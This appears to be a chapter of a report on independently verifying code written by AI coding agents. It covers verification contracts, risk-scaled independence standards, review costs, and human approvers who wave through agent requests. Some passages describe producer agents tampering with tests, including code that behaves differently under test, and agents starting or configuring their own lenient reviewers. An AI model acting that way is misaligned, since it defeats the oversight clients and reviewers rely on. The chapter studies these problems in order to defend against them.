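An adversarial agent adds little to a claim that a complete, easy-to-run oracle already settles, provided the producer cannot influence that oracle. For example, if a small checker examines every list that a sorting program returns, a second model's opinion on whether those lists are sorted is redundant. The second model might still find that the program is slow or leaks data, but those are separate claims.

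There are four situations in which the client does need one:

- *The specification is ambiguous.* The agent looks for an input on which two reasonable readings give different results, such as the refund.
- *The tests are thin.* In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the producer wrote a search pattern for log files and tested it only on lines where the date came after the network address. The reviewer tried a line with the date first, and the pattern missed it.
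- *No reference exists.* The agent has to work from the requirements and try to break them one by one.
- *The producer may have tampered with the check.* An ordinary program can compare the test files with a protected copy. The agent then reads the code for subtler tricks, such as a function that behaves differently when a test is running.

A client can also test the oracle by giving the agent the tests and asking it to write the worst program that still passes them. For the invoice function, it might submit one that rounds on every line, which would pass if every test invoice had a single line. Such a program can be wrong throughout, whereas mutation testing makes only small changes. The producer should not see these programs, because each one shows how to pass the tests with incorrect code.

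The agent should also look for a correct program that fails the tests. For example, it could write an invoice function that adds the lines in a different order or stores amounts as whole cents. If this function fails a test, the test probably depends on how the original code works and not on the client's rule.

### The process that Sion and April propose

Sion and April turn these ideas into a fixed process in which a person decides what evidence the verifier must gather and whether that evidence is good enough.

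The process starts with a *verification contract*, which states what someone must demonstrate before the client accepts the program. In Sion and April's example, the requirement is that users can read only the documents they own. The contract breaks it down as follows:

- *Guarantees.* Nobody gets a document without logging in. No request by one user returns another user's document, whether directly or through a list, a search or an export. The service rejects expired logins and never returns a deleted document.
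- *Required evidence.* Tests must cover sequences of requests and try random document numbers. They must also catch every fault planted in the code that checks permissions.
- *Open question.* May an administrator read all documents?

An agent can draft the contract, but a person has to approve it before any code exists, so the producer cannot adjust the claims to fit what it has built. For the invoice function, the contract could require a property test on invoices with several lines and list refunds as an open question.

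Next, the verifier writes and freezes its first tests without seeing the code, now using the contract as well as the specification. These tests check whether the program meets the specification. The verifier then gets read-only access to the code and adds evidence specific to it, such as tests for planted faults that the first tests missed. The added tests check whether the evidence would expose a fault in this particular program.

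The process ends with an *assurance report*, which marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified and lists the evidence. Sion and April's sample report blocks a release because retrying a payment after a timeout created two transactions. It also lists simultaneous retries on several servers as untested. The report gives no overall trust score because nobody has tested a way to combine such different kinds of evidence into one number.

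In their experiment, the same-model verifier detected planted faults 220 times across all runs. Both the early and later tests caught the fault in 186 cases, the early tests alone in 27 and the later tests alone in 7. These counts can overstate the importance of the early tests, because the verifier wrote the later ones to fill gaps and they had less left to find. A verifier that saw the code from the start caught slightly more faults (93.7%) than one that never saw it (90.6%), and using both stages caught 95.4%.

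Writing tests before seeing the code had a clearer advantage in exposing ambiguities in the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one specification. Same-model verifiers that started from the specification often asked about two of them, including whether an empty payment key was valid, while a verifier that saw the code from the start asked about neither. GPT-5.5 also started from the specification but didn't ask about either point, so the result depends on the model as well as on when it sees the code.

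The experiment tested only part of the process. The verifiers worked directly from specifications, with no contracts for a person to approve and no assurance reports to read. Sion and April say a user study is still needed to find out whether the reports improve release decisions.

### Independence rules that scale with risk

Few clients would go through all these checks for a script that renames files. Engineers of critical systems have long matched the amount of independent checking to the harm a failure could cause, and two standards show how.

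IEEE 1012 is a standard for verification and validation from the engineering association IEEE. Its 2004 edition, which IEEE (2005) has since replaced, assigns software to one of four integrity levels and considers three kinds of independence:

- *Technical independence* means that the verifiers form their own view of the problem, so that they do not share the assumptions that hid an error from the developers.
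- *Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation chooses what to test, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval.
- *Financial independence* means that the developers do not control the verifiers' budget.

At the highest level, where a failure could kill people or cause major losses, regulations generally require all three kinds of independence. One level down, the edition describes it as appropriate for the verifiers to report to the main contractor, which weakens managerial independence. The current edition, which IEEE (2025) lists as IEEE 1012-2024, also covers hardware and whole systems and still sets its requirements by integrity level.

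DO-178C, the main standard for software in commercial aircraft, assigns software a level from A to E according to what a failure could do to the aircraft and the people on board. In its guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European aviation regulator EASA tells applicants who use the standard to satisfy every objective for their software's level. Some objectives require independence, meaning the person who verifies an item cannot be the person who wrote it. The table gives the counts published by Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools.

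| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Other published counts of independent objectives are slightly lower, at 30 for level A and 2 for level D. By either count, levels A and C differ mainly in how much of the work someone else has to check, since the total number of objectives falls only from 71 to 62.

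Independence depends on who wrote and who verified each item under DO-178C, and also on who controls the verifiers under IEEE 1012. Control matters for coding agents because a producer can start its own reviewer, write its instructions and decide when the review is sufficient. Such a reviewer has little managerial independence, even if it has a fresh context or comes from another company. Sion and April therefore require that the producer's controlling program does not start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace financial independence with a rule that the verifier's goal must not depend on the producer's success.

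DO-178C dates from 2011 and does not settle whether a second session of the same model counts as a different person. The evidence that models are lenient towards their own errors is a good reason not to assume it does, at least at the higher levels.

The US National Academies advise broader independent checks when an undiscovered error would have serious consequences, especially if the changes are large and the deadline is critical. But they also warn that tight deadlines and budgets tempt managers to cut those checks. A client can guard against this by setting the level of checking before the work starts.

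### Checking the checker

Anyone can confirm a counterexample, no matter who found it, by running the code, as with the refund that gives −3.46. When an AI verifier gives a verdict that has to be taken on trust, someone has to check it because the verifier can be wrong, and that check could be wrong too.

People also tend to discover a mistaken test when the producer can object to it, as happened with the defect in Sion and April's testing software. Sion and April conclude that such software should reject tests it cannot run instead of reporting them as failed.

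Objections won't reveal that a check has passed faulty code, because the producer has no reason to dispute a pass. The client can instead run the whole check on a program known to be correct and on several known to be faulty. This doesn't prove that the check will catch the next fault, but it measures the detection rate, so the client doesn't need an endless series of checkers, each checking the last. A person should decide how high that rate must be, based on the harm a missed fault would do.

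### The cost of review

Running a second model usually costs little compared with producing the code. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 ways of organising checks on about 30 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks. Averaged over the seven models, these were the results for two of the approaches:

| Approach | Gain on command-line tasks | Cost relative to no added check | Gain on software issues | Cost relative to no added check |
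|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reviewer in a fresh context | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 1.13 to 1.25 times | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.04 times |
| Agent told that its work is not finished | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 1.60 to 1.76 times | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.56 times |

The separate reviewer was cheaper partly because it ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less per token than six of the seven producers. Rejecting the agent's work made the agent use more of its own tokens, which were more expensive. Adding more reviewers brought smaller gains. On the command-line tasks, using four reviewers instead of one raised the success rate from 62.7% to 65.8% and the total cost by a third.

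Trębacz and colleagues also found that checking code can take fewer tokens than writing it. Their reviewer caught a large share of known serious issues with a small fraction of the tokens the producer used. But as they reduced its token budget, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

Cloudflare uses up to seven specialised reviewers for each change, with more for riskier changes. The reviewers cover areas such as security and performance, and a coordinating agent removes duplicate findings and judges severity. According to a summary on daily.dev, the median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $0.98 over 131,246 runs in 30 days.

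People's time can cost much more than the review itself. Suppose a fault costs $500 to fix after release. At $0.98 per review, reviews pay for themselves if about one in 510 prevents such a fault. If a developer on $60 an hour also spends five minutes reading each review, the cost rises to $5.98 per review, and about one in 84 has to prevent such a fault.

Some evidence suggests that AI reviews do not save this time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites a controlled study in which expert developers with AI-generated reviews found additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and did not finish faster. It also cites a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, where developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer to close on average. These results are a strong argument against sending every comment to a person, but a weaker one against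 reviews in which the producer deals with the counterexamples first.

Leaving out review can also shift work to someone else. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. The respondents were willing to review them if the change had a limited scope, a clear reason, evidence beyond the automatic tests and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Rahman and colleagues use the term *reviewability debt* for the work that falls to reviewers when these are missing.

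Without AI review, many changes would get no review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review.

### People who approve what they have not understood

A process that ends with a person's decision depends on how much attention that person pays. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to run a command. In an experiment, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

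Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most such requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that a person asked to approve hundreds of findings may get worse at it as they go.

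In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers were similarly concerned that relying too much on AI would make code reviews shallower. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' writing, describes how this could become a cycle: developers who review code superficially understand less of it, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change.

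On the other hand, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people do not approve everything by reflex. Sion and April's process relies on this kind of decision. A person reads a contract whose length depends on the requirements and risks, not on the amount of code, and later sees the counterexamples and a list of what nobody verified.

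The wording of the request probably matters too. A client can quickly say yes to "Approve the invoice service?", but has to understand the question to choose between refunding 3.46 and 3.47 euros. To test whether its reviewers are paying attention, a company can occasionally insert a report with a known fault, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, and count how many people approve it.
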